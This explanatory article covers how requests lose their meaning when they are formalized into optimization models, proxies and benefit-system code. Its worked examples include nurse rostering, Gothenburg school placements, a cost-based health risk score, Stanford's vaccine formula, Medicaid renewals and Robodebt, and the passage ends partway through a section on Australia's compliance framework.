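# How stakeholder requests get lost when they are turned into formal constraints

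## From a spoken request to a formal model

Formalization is the translation of a request in ordinary language into constraints, rules, scores or code that a machine can apply, or the result of that translation. The request can be anything from a remark in a corridor to a statute. Hospitals formalize requests when they set up software to draw up staff rosters, governments do it when they program a benefit law into a payment system, and programmers do it when they turn a customer's description into working code. Requests come from stakeholders, who are the people whose wishes the system should serve or who have to live with its decisions. Both the manager who orders a roster and the nurse who works it are stakeholders.

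Ordinary language leaves open many details that a machine needs, and whoever fills them in may choose something the stakeholder never wanted. An intent mismatch is a difference between what the stakeholder meant and what was formalized. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an "intent gap" that has always troubled software engineering, and argues that language models (AI systems that can write code from a plain description) widen it because they produce plausible code faster than people can review it. Its smallest example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer will keep a single 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another will delete both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. Both programs run and fit the request.

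### Who does what

In operations research, the discipline that uses mathematical models to plan deliveries, timetables, stock and the like, a request usually passes through several hands. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, describe the customary division of labour. A stakeholder describes the task and its business rules, domain specialists work out what the description means in their trade, operations-research experts write the mathematical model, and modellers put the model into code. A solver, which is a program that finds the best solution the constraints allow, then computes the answer. For a hospital ward with weekend shifts to fill, the chain looks roughly like this:

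| Step | Who usually does it | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Stakeholder | Nobody should feel put upon over weekends |
| Problem statement | Stakeholder, with a domain specialist | "Share the ten weekend shifts fairly" |
| Choice of variables | Operations-research expert | The number of weekend shifts each nurse works |
| Constraints and objective | Operations-research expert | A formula for "fairly" |
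| Code | Modeller or programmer | The same formula in a programming language |
| Answer | Solver | A roster |

Organizations divide the work of turning requests into a model in different ways. At Sherwood Forest Hospitals (SFHFT), a trust in England's National Health Service (NHS), the *Roster Management Policy for Agenda for Change (AfC) Staff* (2024) makes the ward leader accountable for the roster, while a separate support team builds the automatic rostering function into each ward's template. The person who knows what the ward considers fair therefore doesn't configure the software. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen, 2025) describes a web application meant to reduce this separation by letting hospital staff set up the model themselves, without mathematical training. One cardiology department already uses it every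 day.

A language model can take over most of the chain at once. In *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a single call to the model covers understanding the description, formalizing it, writing the code and checking the code against the description. No domain specialist is there between these stages to object to an interpretation.

### The parts of a model

A decision variable is a quantity that the solver can set. In a typical roster, it equals 1 if a given nurse works a given shift and 0 if not. Lian and colleagues instruct the language model to decide whether each variable can take fractional values, using the test question "can you order 2.7 pallets?", because such models tend to allow fractions of things that only come whole.

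The objective is the quantity that an optimization program maximizes or minimizes, such as the number of nurses' requests granted in a roster. A hard constraint is a condition that every accepted solution must meet, such as one shift per nurse per day. A soft constraint is a condition that a solution may break, with a stated penalty in the objective. For example, the rules of the *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (2015) set a penalty of 30 points for each nurse short of the ideal staffing level, and the same penalty for giving a nurse only one day of a weekend when that nurse should work both days or neither. Whoever chose these weights decided, in effect, that splitting a nurse's weekend is as bad as being one nurse short of ideal staffing.

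Whether a constraint is hard or soft is also a matter of interpretation. Timefold, which makes scheduling software, treats contract obligations as soft in its example *Nurse rostering (INRC 2010)* because the business frequently violates them. Among the departments that Meier and colleagues modelled, internal medicine must fill all its regular duties, but cardiology is so short of physicians that the model may leave any duty empty. The cardiology department then borrows doctors from elsewhere or pays for external staff.

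Some formalizations need no solver. A rule-based decision system applies fixed if-then rules to one case at a time, such as refusing a nurse a third weekend if she has already worked two that month. A learning agent is a program that improves by trial and error. A reward function scores each step the agent takes, and the agent learns to maximize the total. A rostering agent might earn one point for every shift it fills and lose five for every rest period it cuts short.

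### Ten weekend shifts

Suppose a ward manager has ten weekend shifts to fill, two full-time nurses and one half-time nurse, and asks for a fair split. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of shifts for the full-time nurses and *c* the number for the half-time nurse. All three are whole numbers, none is negative, and one hard constraint is beyond dispute:

    a + b + c = 10

One modeller takes "fairly" to mean that the numbers may differ by at most one:

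    |a − b| ≤ 1,   |a − c| ≤ 1,   |b − c| ≤ 1

Ten weekend shifts can't be divided equally among three nurses, so one works 4 and the other two work 3 each. Three rosters satisfy the rule, and in one of them the half-time nurse works 4. The constraints don't penalize that roster, even though the half-time nurse then works the equivalent of 8 weekend shifts per full-time post, compared with 3 for each colleague.

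A second modeller takes "fairly" to mean in proportion to hours. With the full-time nurses at 1 and the half-time nurse at 0.5, the hours add up to 2.5:

    nurse's shifts = 10 × (nurse's hours ÷ 2.5)
    a = 4,   b = 4,   c = 2

Only this roster satisfies the second rule, but it breaks the first because 4 and 2 differ by two. No roster therefore satisfies both formalizations of the same short request.

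The solver succeeds on both. *Optimization Status Codes*, part of the manual for the commercial solver Gurobi, defines the status OPTIMAL as "Model was solved to optimality (subject to tolerances)", which is a statement about the model. The ward example has no objective, so any roster that meets the constraints counts as optimal, including the one with the half-time nurse on 4.

With an eleventh shift, the second rule would require 4.4, 4.4 and 2.2 shifts, and a solver restricted to whole numbers would find no solution. That failure would alert the modeller to the need to choose a way of rounding, which is another decision about fairness. If the variables allowed fractions, the solver would return 4.4 without reporting an error.

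Both readings are used in practice. Google's *Employee Scheduling*, a programming tutorial, spreads nine shifts over four nurses by giving each nurse two and letting the ninth go to anyone. A nurses' collective agreement in the contract database Law Insider caps weekend duty at eighteen weekends a year for both full-time and part-time nurses. In Meier and colleagues' internal medicine department, by contrast, a physician's target is proportional to the days the physician is present, multiplied by the employment rate. Their third department, in orthopaedics and trauma surgery, had a detailed fairness model until a new collective agreement replaced it with ceilings of four night duties and two weekends a month, with money owed for each breach. Such a ceiling might satisfy everyone on the ward but still leave the distribution of shifts largely open. With a limit of four weekend shifts per nurse,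 three nurses could work 3, 3 and 4 shifts, or 4, 4 and 2.

Other researchers measure fairness differently. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (2024) measures it in nurse scheduling by dividing the satisfaction of the worst-off nurse by that of the best-off, using each nurse's own scores for the shifts. *A Component Based Heuristic Search method with Adaptive Perturbations* (2008), a study of rosters at a large UK hospital, takes earlier weekends into account so that unpopular shifts even out over time. By that standard, 3, 3, 4 could be perfectly fair if the half-time nurse had worked no weekends the month before.

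The ward manager's own rulebook may not settle the matter either. The *Staff Rostering Procedure* (2023) of the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS trust sets total hours at 150 in four weeks for a full-time employee and pro rata for a part-time one, and nobody should end up more than one shift length over or under. On who gets which shifts, it requires only that they be "equitably allocated to all staff in accordance with their contract of employment". The mention of the contract suggests a proportional split, but a modeller would still have to supply the formula.

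### Verification and validation

Suppose the manager meant proportion, but the modeller wrote the rule that shift counts may differ by at most one. A tester who adds up the shifts and compares the numbers will find everything in order. This is verification, which checks that a system meets its formal statement. However thorough the tester is, verification cannot expose the error, because the formal statement contains the wrong rule. Validation checks that the formal statement matches the request, and for that the tester has to go back to the manager. Lahiri likewise argues that only the user can judge whether a program specification is correct.

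The roster in this case came from a silent failure, a formalization that runs without error but solves a different problem from the one asked. Lian and colleagues give a matching definition for code written by language models, in which the code executes and the solver accepts the solution, but the formal model does not capture everything in the description. They found such failures to be common on hard problems. In one of their examples, a stock-planning model leaves out the fact that goods perish, so its optimal plan is full of expired stock.

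A silent failure can be harder to notice when the solver happens to produce a reasonable-looking roster. Under the first rule, the solver might just as well have given the fourth shift to a full-time nurse. The half-time nurse would then have 3 shifts, still one more than the manager intended, but the roster would look much less odd. The rule would still not match the manager's request, and next month's roster could make the mismatch obvious.

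Hospitals do validate rosters, at least once they are finished. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Nursing and midwifery e-rostering* (2019) recommends approval first by the person who created the roster and then by a senior member of staff, after an analysis to ensure that it is "in budget, fair, safe and efficient". Worcestershire Acute Hospitals Trust's *E-Rostering Policy for all staff excluding Medics* (2026) makes automatic rostering the norm but requires managers always to check that the allocation is fair. Its approval checklist also sets a range of 10 to 20 percent for rule breakages, and any figure outside that range is a reason to review the roster's settings. This check is unusual because it prompts reviewers to question the formalization itself. Most of these checks cover one roster at a time, and a reviewer who sees 3, 3 and 4 in a column has to remember that the third nurse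 works half the hours.

### Bugs, bad data and regret

A bad roster can also come from a coding bug. Suppose the modeller chose proportion, as the manager wished, but the programmer stored each nurse's working time as a whole number, so that 0.5 became 0. The half-time nurse drops out of the calculation and the solver returns 5, 5 and 0. Li and colleagues make the same distinction: turning "exactly two" into "at most two" is an error between the request and the model, while leaving a constraint out of the program is an error between the model and the code. A bug can go unnoticed as easily as a mismatch, but verification can find it because the formula on paper is right and the code differs from it.

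Bad data can produce the same roster. If the code is correct but the half-time nurse's hours are blank in the staff record, and the program reads a blank as zero, the result is again 5, 5 and 0. The fix in this case is to correct the record, but nobody can tell from the roster alone which of the two causes is responsible.

Regret is harder to separate from mismatch. The manager may have meant a proportional split, received 4, 4 and 2, and then disliked it, perhaps because one of the full-time nurses looks after small children at weekends. By the definitions above, the translation was correct, but the manager now wants something else. Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) give reason to expect this often in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*. They asked 51 healthcare workers what fairness in shift scheduling means. Twenty-five spoke only of equality, 11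 only of individual need and 11 of both. The same people then rated decisions in imagined conflicts between two colleagues who wanted the same day off. Decisions for the colleague with the greater need averaged 5.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.57 for decisions that evened out free time.

These people may have changed their minds when they met a concrete case, or need may have been part of what they meant by "fair" all along and the general question did not bring it out. If so, the regret is a mismatch after all, and it began before any modeller was involved. Uhde and colleagues interviewed a nurse who at first complained about a co-worker whose special agreement allowed her to work only mornings because of her children. When asked how a planner should deal with such agreements, the nurse said they were actually fair. A modeller who had written down her complaint as the requirement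 would have produced a rule that she rejected in the same interview.

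## Replacing what was asked for with something measurable

A modeller who understood what the ward manager meant by "fairly" could write it as a formula, because rostering software already counts shifts. But many requests concern things that no database contains. No hospital has a record of how ill a patient will be next year, and few school authorities know how hard a journey is for a twelve-year-old. A program can only compare numbers, so the modeller replaces what the stakeholder cares about with something measurable, which programmers and statisticians usually call a proxy.

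Some stand-ins measure the wrong thing. If a call centre wants to solve callers' problems but scores its staff on calls closed per hour, staff can raise their scores by hanging up before the problem is solved. Other stand-ins match the target well on average but fail for a predictable group of people. Straight-line distance is a decent guide to walking distance in most neighbourhoods, but a very poor one for a child who lives across a river from the school. These errors are harder to catch because a tester who looks only at overall accuracy will see good results.

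### School places in Gothenburg

In the spring of 2020, Gothenburg, Sweden, allocated school places by computer program for the first time, when about 12,000 pupils were due to start at a new school. The request came from the law, as Charlotta Kronblad explains in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025). The Swedish Education Act requires cities to follow the parents' choice of school unless that would deprive another child of a place near home. Under case law, a city that ranks pupils by distance must measure the distance along the walking or cycling route.

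The city's published rules agreed with the case law. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020), a press release on corrected placements, states that every pupil has the right to a school within about two, four or eight kilometres of home, depending on age, measured along the walking or cycling route. The program measured distance in a straight line. About a hundred children from Majorna, a central district, were placed at Lindholmen across the river, a journey by tram, bus and boat. Other children did not get places at schools they could see from their kitchen windows.

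An invented map shows how the ranking reverses. Distances are in kilometres, and all streets run north–south or east–west. The river runs along y = 0, and its only bridge is at (4, 0). Ada lives south of the river at (0, −1). North School is at (0, 1) and South School is at (−4.5, −1).

    Straight line:   Ada to North = 2
                     Ada to South = 4.5

    On foot:         Ada to North = (4 + 1) + (1 + 4) = 10
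                     Ada to South = 4.5

North School is less than half as far away as South School in a straight line, but more than twice as far on foot, because Ada has to walk to the bridge and then back along the other bank.

Two more pupils, Bo at (2.5, 1) and Cia at (10, 1), live north of the river. There are also two more schools on their side, East School at (6, 1) and Far East School at (15, 1). Each school has one place, and the program matches the closest pupil and school first.

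| Pupil | Place by straight line | Walk | Place by walking distance | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | North | 10 km | South | 4.5 km |
| Bo | East | 3.5 km | North | 2.5 km |
| Cia | Far East | 5 km | East | 4 km |

Ada takes the place at North School that should have gone to Bo, Bo takes Cia's place at East School, and Cia has to go to a school further away. All three are in the wrong school, although the program mismeasured only Ada's journey. Ada's parents will complain at once, but Bo's and Cia's parents can check the distance on a map and find it ordinary. In a shorter account for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS, 2025), Kronblad points out that a family's placement may depend on a faulty decision about another child five steps away in the chain.

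### Counting the misplaced pupils

Published figures for the number of children affected range from several hundred to "thousands". The main figures count different things, though they all come from Kronblad, who sued the city and whose son was among the pupils. The announcement of her talk, Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), gives a figure of over 1,000 for children placed in schools that a lawfully coded program would not have assigned them. The figure of about 700 in the article for FEPS covers children who had to complete junior high school at the wrong school, not those whose placement the city corrected.

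The city did correct some placements. According to Kronblad's chapter, it admitted that it had ignored its own eight-kilometre limit and offered new places to the 450 pupils beyond it. The city's own count is about 500 new decisions that spring, including pupils who were entitled to a new place for other reasons (Göteborgs Stad, *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten*, 2020). If "over 1,000" means about 1,150, subtracting the 450 leaves 700, but Kronblad doesn't present the figures as a sum. Getting an exact number would require rerunning the allocation with the same choices and places but with walking distances.

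The city's statistics can't settle the matter. In 2020, 13 percent of pupils, or roughly 1,560 children, got none of the schools they had chosen, up from 4 percent the year before, even though families could now list five schools instead of three. Some of these children would have missed out under any rule because they chose popular schools. The figure would leave out a child like Bo if he got his second choice but it was the wrong school for him. The statistics also cast some doubt on the FEPS article's statement that the code optimized only for distance. Since 78 percent of pupils got their first choice, either the program gave the choices some weight or many parents chose the nearest school.

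On the invented map, the eight-kilometre remedy helps only Ada. Bo and Cia live well within the limit, so they would get no offer. When the city announced its first corrections, it promised that no pupil would lose a place they wanted to keep. The promise was considerate towards families who had already made plans, but it ruled out a fresh allocation, so the chains could not be repaired systematically.

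### Appeals, audit and lawsuit

Parents found the error quickly. The decisions came out on the afternoon of 30 April 2020, and by that evening the families in one class, whose children had been given places in eight different schools, were phoning each other. By 20 May about 875 families had appealed and about 2,500 had applied for a different school. In July the city answered some 2,100 such applications, some of them unrelated to the spring's placements. It made about 500 offers and refused the other 1,600, often because the schools were full.

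The city's auditors confirmed the cause ten and a half months after the parents had noticed the result. According to Kronblad's summary of their report, the school authority had ignored headteachers and the software's developers when they warned it about straight-line distances. It had entered wrong addresses for some schools. It had also checked only a handful of placements before sending them out, partly because it feared that administrators would be tempted to alter individual decisions. Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021) records that the auditors gave the school committee an *anmärkning*, the more serious of their two grades of criticism, although they still recommended discharging it from liability.

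The fear of tampering had some basis. An external review commissioned by the city found that parents, managers and politicians had all put improper pressure on case officers, though spot checks found no pupil who had gained a place that way (summarized in Göteborgs Stad, *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar*, 2020). But looking at a map of the Majorna placements would have been enough to check the program's output, and nobody would have had to alter it.

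Kronblad sued in May 2020. She asked the administrative court to review the legality of the code and the whole process instead of her own son's placement, because a successful individual appeal changes one child's placement but leaves the rule in place. She also argued that the program had decided the placements by itself. Swedish law did not let municipalities automate such decisions until July 2022. The city replied, without submitting any evidence, that the program was only a support tool for human decisions and that the city had done its best to respect parents' wishes.

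The judges held that Kronblad had to "disprove the claims of the authority". She had asked the city for the algorithm in about 20 emails and never received it, so she worked out from the actual placements what rule must have produced them, and submitted that analysis. The court found this insufficient and did not ask for the code. A higher court refused to hear an appeal. She then sent the auditors' report to the Supreme Administrative Court, which also declined to hear the case and gave no reasons, so no court ever examined the program.

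An individual case can be much easier to prove than Kronblad's, which required proving how a program worked when only the city could inspect it. In *Dom 3393-24* (2024), the same court, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, annulled a placement after a mother explained one fact about her own family: her child's older brother had a place at the school they wanted, which gave the younger child priority. The city did not dispute this, and the judges saw no reason to doubt her.

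Most of the public information about the lawsuit comes from the person who lost it. The audit supports her on the straight-line distances. It also weakens the claim that the program was a support tool, because the official who formally made the decisions had not seen them. The city apologized in May 2020 for not doing the placement work well enough. Its external review suggested that poor communication had led parents to think they had a right to the school they wanted, so some may have expected more than any allocation could give. In *When Justice Is Blind to Algorithms*, Kronblad, Essen and Mahring (2024) mainly blame the way public institutions avoided dealing with the consequences. The program used no machine learning, and anyone told how it measured distance could have understood the error.

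The following spring, the share of pupils who got none of the schools they chose fell to 5 percent, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola*. This is weak evidence that the problem had been fixed, because fewer pupils needed a place that year and a smaller share of families had made a choice.

### Health costs in place of health needs

A map was enough to expose the stand-in in Gothenburg, but researchers needed thousands of medical records to do the same in American health care. Many hospitals run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier access to appointments. They find these patients with commercial software that gives each patient a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used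 product of this kind. The software used the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much a patient would cost in the coming year, and it did not use race as an input.

The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified automatically for the program. The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26 percent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also indicated that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score.

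Yet the score predicted cost well. Black and White patients with equal scores later cost about the same, so a tester who compared predicted with actual spending would have approved the software. But spending did not reflect illness equally in the two groups. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Someone who can't get to a specialist, for example, may be very ill and still cost an insurer little. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care and to the way doctors and the health system treat Black patients, among other causes.

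In a simulated program where Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick, the Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. New models were also trained on the same data, with only the target variable (the quantity a model learns to predict) changed. When the target was total cost, 14.1 percent of the patients in the top 3 percent were Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7 percent. Retraining may have closed less of the gap because a model has to forecast illnesses, while the simulation compared illnesses already on record.

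The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is itself a stand-in for health. It includes only diagnosed illnesses, and people who see doctors less often have more undiagnosed ones, so the true gap could be larger than the study found. The case is still unusually good evidence about stand-ins because the researchers could change only what the model predicted, keeping the patients and data the same. The problem also took a long time to emerge. The article appeared four years after the last of the records it used, and outsiders found the problem only because they had access to both the scores and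 the patients' health information.

### Vaccine points at Stanford

Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, received its first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020 and used a points formula to decide which staff should go first. Caroline Chen reported the result for ProPublica in *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). Residents are doctors in training, and many of Stanford's roughly 1,300 were treating Covid patients in person. Guo and Hao (2020), in *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors*, an article for MIT Technology Review, described the formula, which had three parts:

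    score = age points + job points + state-guideline points
    (maximum 3.48)

Age points rose with every year, and staff over 65 or under 25 got a bonus. Job points made up the largest part and depended on how common Covid-19 had been among people in the same role and department, and on that role's share of all the tests the hospital had carried out. The last part followed guidance from California's health department, which placed medical residents in the highest tier.

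Each part was a plausible stand-in for some kind of risk, but none of the job points measured contact with infected patients. An employee who worked from home and caught the virus at a family dinner would have raised a department's figures as much as a nurse who caught it on the ward. Most residents are also too old for the bonus for young employees and too young to earn many points by age. A chief resident explained to colleagues, in an email that Chen quotes, that residents had no fixed location to enter in the formula because they rotate between departments.

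With invented weights, the missing department alone can decide the order:

| Employee | Age | Department | Role | State guidance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, 29, on a Covid ward | 0.29 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Professor, 64, working from home | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.29 |

If the formula gave the resident 0.40 points for the ward where she was actually working, she would have 1.39 and go ahead of the professor. The state guidance favours her in both versions, but in the first it doesn't outweigh the rest. (How to weigh several goals against each other is a difficulty of its own.)

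Residents protested the day after the list came out, and Stanford apologized and promised a new plan. The chief residents wrote to the hospital's leaders that, as they understood it, someone had identified the error two days before the release and the leaders had gone ahead anyway. Residents caught the mistake quickly because they knew who was on the wards and who was at home. The patients in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had no similar way to learn that someone healthier had the same score.

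### How a team settles on a target

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how people choose a measurable stand-in, based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team in the United States. One project concerned a business that collected loan applications from car buyers with poor or short credit histories and sold them to dealers as leads. The managers wanted higher-quality leads.

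At first the team took this to mean matching each applicant with a dealer who was likely to finance the purchase, but the records of whom each dealer had financed before were too limited. The team used credit scores instead, reasoning that dealers would more readily finance people with higher ones. The request for "better leads" became the task of predicting whether an applicant's score was above a certain threshold.

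The two versions would treat some applicants differently. A dealer who specializes in buyers with very low scores might want the people whom the second version marks as poor leads, and those people might lose their best chance of a loan. Passi and Barocas found that the team rarely discussed such consequences openly. The problem changed in negotiations over what the data could support and what the business would accept, and each change had a sensible practical reason. Cost was probably chosen as the target for the hospital risk score for similar reasons, since insurers already have a cost figure for every patient, while a measure of health would have to be put together from diagnoses and test results.

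## Benefit systems that coded the law wrongly

Gothenburg's school authority had a legal rule for measuring distance but used a program that applied a different one. Benefit agencies have made the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale. A benefit law is about as careful as a request can be, because lawyers draft it, legislators debate it and anyone can read it. A programmer coding it has less to guess than a modeller asked by a ward manager for a "fair" roster. Even so, the program can get a single element of the law wrong. State Medicaid systems in the United States applied a rule to the wrong unit, Australia's Robodebt scheme used the wrong period, and a later Australian system did not distinguish "must" from "may".

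### Whole households in place of individuals

Medicaid is the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The federal government sets the main rules, and each state runs its own program on its own computer systems. States must regularly check that each member still qualifies. To spare people paperwork, a state must first try to confirm this from information it already has, such as wage records, and may send a form only if that information doesn't settle the question. Officials call a renewal without a form an *ex parte* renewal.

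The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Breaking News*, a post from August 2023, quotes the federal regulation. If its data are good enough, a state "must make a redetermination of eligibility without requiring information from the individual". It must then notify "the individual", who doesn't have to return the notice if everything in it is correct. The passage never mentions households, but many state systems judged the household as a whole:

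    Regulation:  If the data show that a person qualifies, renew that person.
                 Otherwise, send that person a form.

The systems renewed coverage for everyone in a household if the data showed that they all qualified. Otherwise, they sent the household a form, and if nobody replied, they ended everyone's coverage.

In this example, a mother and daughter have an income of $3,000 a month. The limits below are invented, but every state sets higher income limits for children than for parents.

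| | Income limit | Qualifies | Under the regulation | In a household system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | $2,500 | No | Receives a form | Receives a form |
| Daughter | $4,000 | Yes | Keeps her coverage | Loses her coverage if nobody returns the form |

The mother may well know that she earns too much and see no point in replying. If she doesn't reply, she loses only her own coverage under the regulation, which she would have lost anyway, but the household system ends her daughter's coverage too. The state then records the girl's loss as "procedural", the category for people who did not complete their paperwork, so its statistics don't show that she still qualified.

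Ordinary testing could easily have missed the error, because the program went wrong only when a household had mixed results and did not reply. It gave the right answer for single adults and for families in which everyone qualified. States are also allowed to schedule the renewals of all household members for the same date, and many did. A programmer could easily have gone from checking all members of a family on the same day to giving them all the same result.

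During the Covid-19 pandemic, states had to keep people enrolled in Medicaid, so a faulty renewal could not end anyone's coverage. When eligibility checks resumed in 2023, the federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), monitored the results and found the error within months. It gave every state 14 days to examine its system. By September, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had admitted to the error, according to a second post by the centre, *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors*.

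According to that post, half a million children had lost coverage by mistake, and the states had to reinstate them all. The figure may include some adults, since the error also affected them. Nevada and Pennsylvania each identified more than 100,000 affected people. The total was probably incomplete, because Georgia had admitted the error but was still working out how many people it affected.

Texas and Florida told CMS that they judged each person's eligibility individually. Texas, however, renewed almost no one's coverage automatically and had already ended it for 500,000 to 750,000 children. Some of those children may no longer have qualified, but a state could pass this check and still be losing eligible children in other ways.

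CMS relied on states to report on themselves. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families suggested a test that outsiders could run without seeing any code. Because children's income limits are higher, a state should be able to use its data to confirm eligibility for a larger share of children than adults. If both groups lose coverage for procedural reasons at the same rate, the state is probably assessing each household as a whole instead of each person. The centre urged CMS to make states report the figures by age, which the test requires. A federal analysis had already projected that 74 percent of the children who lost coverage would still be eligible.

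Nobody has established how long the error lasted. In its post, the centre suspects that states had been ending coverage wrongly for a decade, which is plausible because they also renewed people's coverage every year before the pandemic. In 2023 they had to check everyone within a short time, which made the damage much easier to see. CMS treated the error as a breach of existing rules. It ordered the states to pause the affected terminations, restore coverage and repair their systems, and it threatened to withhold federal money from any that refused.

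### A year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depends on what they earned in it. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to find people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure, drawing on the 2023 report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme. The program took a person's annual earnings from the tax office, divided them by 26 and compared the result with the earnings reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that the report was correct. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

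The Royal Commission concluded that this did not follow the method of calculating income in the Social Security Act 1991:

    Act:       income in a fortnight = earnings in that fortnight
    Robodebt:  income in a fortnight = earnings in the whole year ÷ 26

The two agree for anyone who earns the same amount all year. They come apart for someone like Lee, an invented claimant who earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and lives on benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no earnings. Suppose that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (These rates are invented too. Amounts from here on are in Australian dollars.)

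    Annual earnings        = 13 × 2,000 = 26,000
    Average per fortnight  = 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000

| Each fortnight on benefits | Under the Act | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $150 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to $5,850, three-quarters of the $7,800 that Lee received, even though she made no mistakes in her reports.

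Many claimants had earnings as uneven as Lee's. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who prepared a report for the Royal Commission, explained on the website Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so a student who finishes a course in December and starts work in January has half a year of benefits and half a year of wages in the same tax year.

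The average stood in for the person's own fortnightly reports, which the department already had on file. A mismatch between those reports and the tax office's figure could have been a good reason to ask a question, but the scheme treated the average as proof if the answer was missing or insufficient. As with the Medicaid forms, not answering counted against the claimant. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have had to find pay slips from five years earlier.

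Beach's (2026) judgment in the victims' class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, asserted against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about $751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. When the Royal Commission reported, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gave a figure of more than 500,000 victims, but the court's figure is more clearly defined.

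In 2014, before Robodebt began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging might not be consistent with the law, so the scheme's flaw was more than a programming mistake. The proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal.

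Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and later told the ANU Reporter that his reaction at the time had been "they can't possibly have done that". Also in 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and wrongly concluded that it complied with the law. According to the Royal Commission, officials had shown the Ombudsman the 2014 advice but falsely said it concerned an earlier version of the plan. The anti-corruption investigators found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. They cleared four of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to them, and did not refer the other two to prosecutors because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal trial.

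When claimants appealed, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in numerous decisions, but the department kept using it. Individual appeals had the same weakness in Gothenburg. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the averaging broke the law. The class action began on 19 November 2019, and in the same month the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. By then the scheme had run for more than four years, and the first legal warning was about five years old.

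The government has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. It cancelled or refunded them and paid about $112 million in 2022 under a first settlement. The case was reopened because of evidence from the Royal Commission, and in June 2026 Beach approved a further $475 million. That includes $35 million for the company that funded the lawsuit. About 125,000 people have registered, as Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. If all are eligible, the average payment will be around $3,500. Fixed payments should reach people between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, but those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

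### Cancelling after "must" became "may"

Since 2018 Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalize job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Someone who repeatedly fails to comply enters a penalty zone, where they lose one week's benefit for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. A third failure cancels the payment, and the person then has to wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations makes the policy, while a separate agency, Services Australia, decides on the penalties and handles the payments.

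The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) prints the relevant provision before and after an amendment of April 2022. Under the old text, if a person had persistently failed to comply and had no reasonable excuse, the head of the department "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Under the new text, the head of the department "may" do so. In practice an officer at Services Australia takes the decision, and that officer now had one more question to consider:

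    Old law:  persistent failure, no reasonable excuse → impose the penalty
    New law:  persistent failure, no reasonable excuse → decide whether to
              impose the penalty
    System:   persistent failure, no reasonable excuse → impose the penalty

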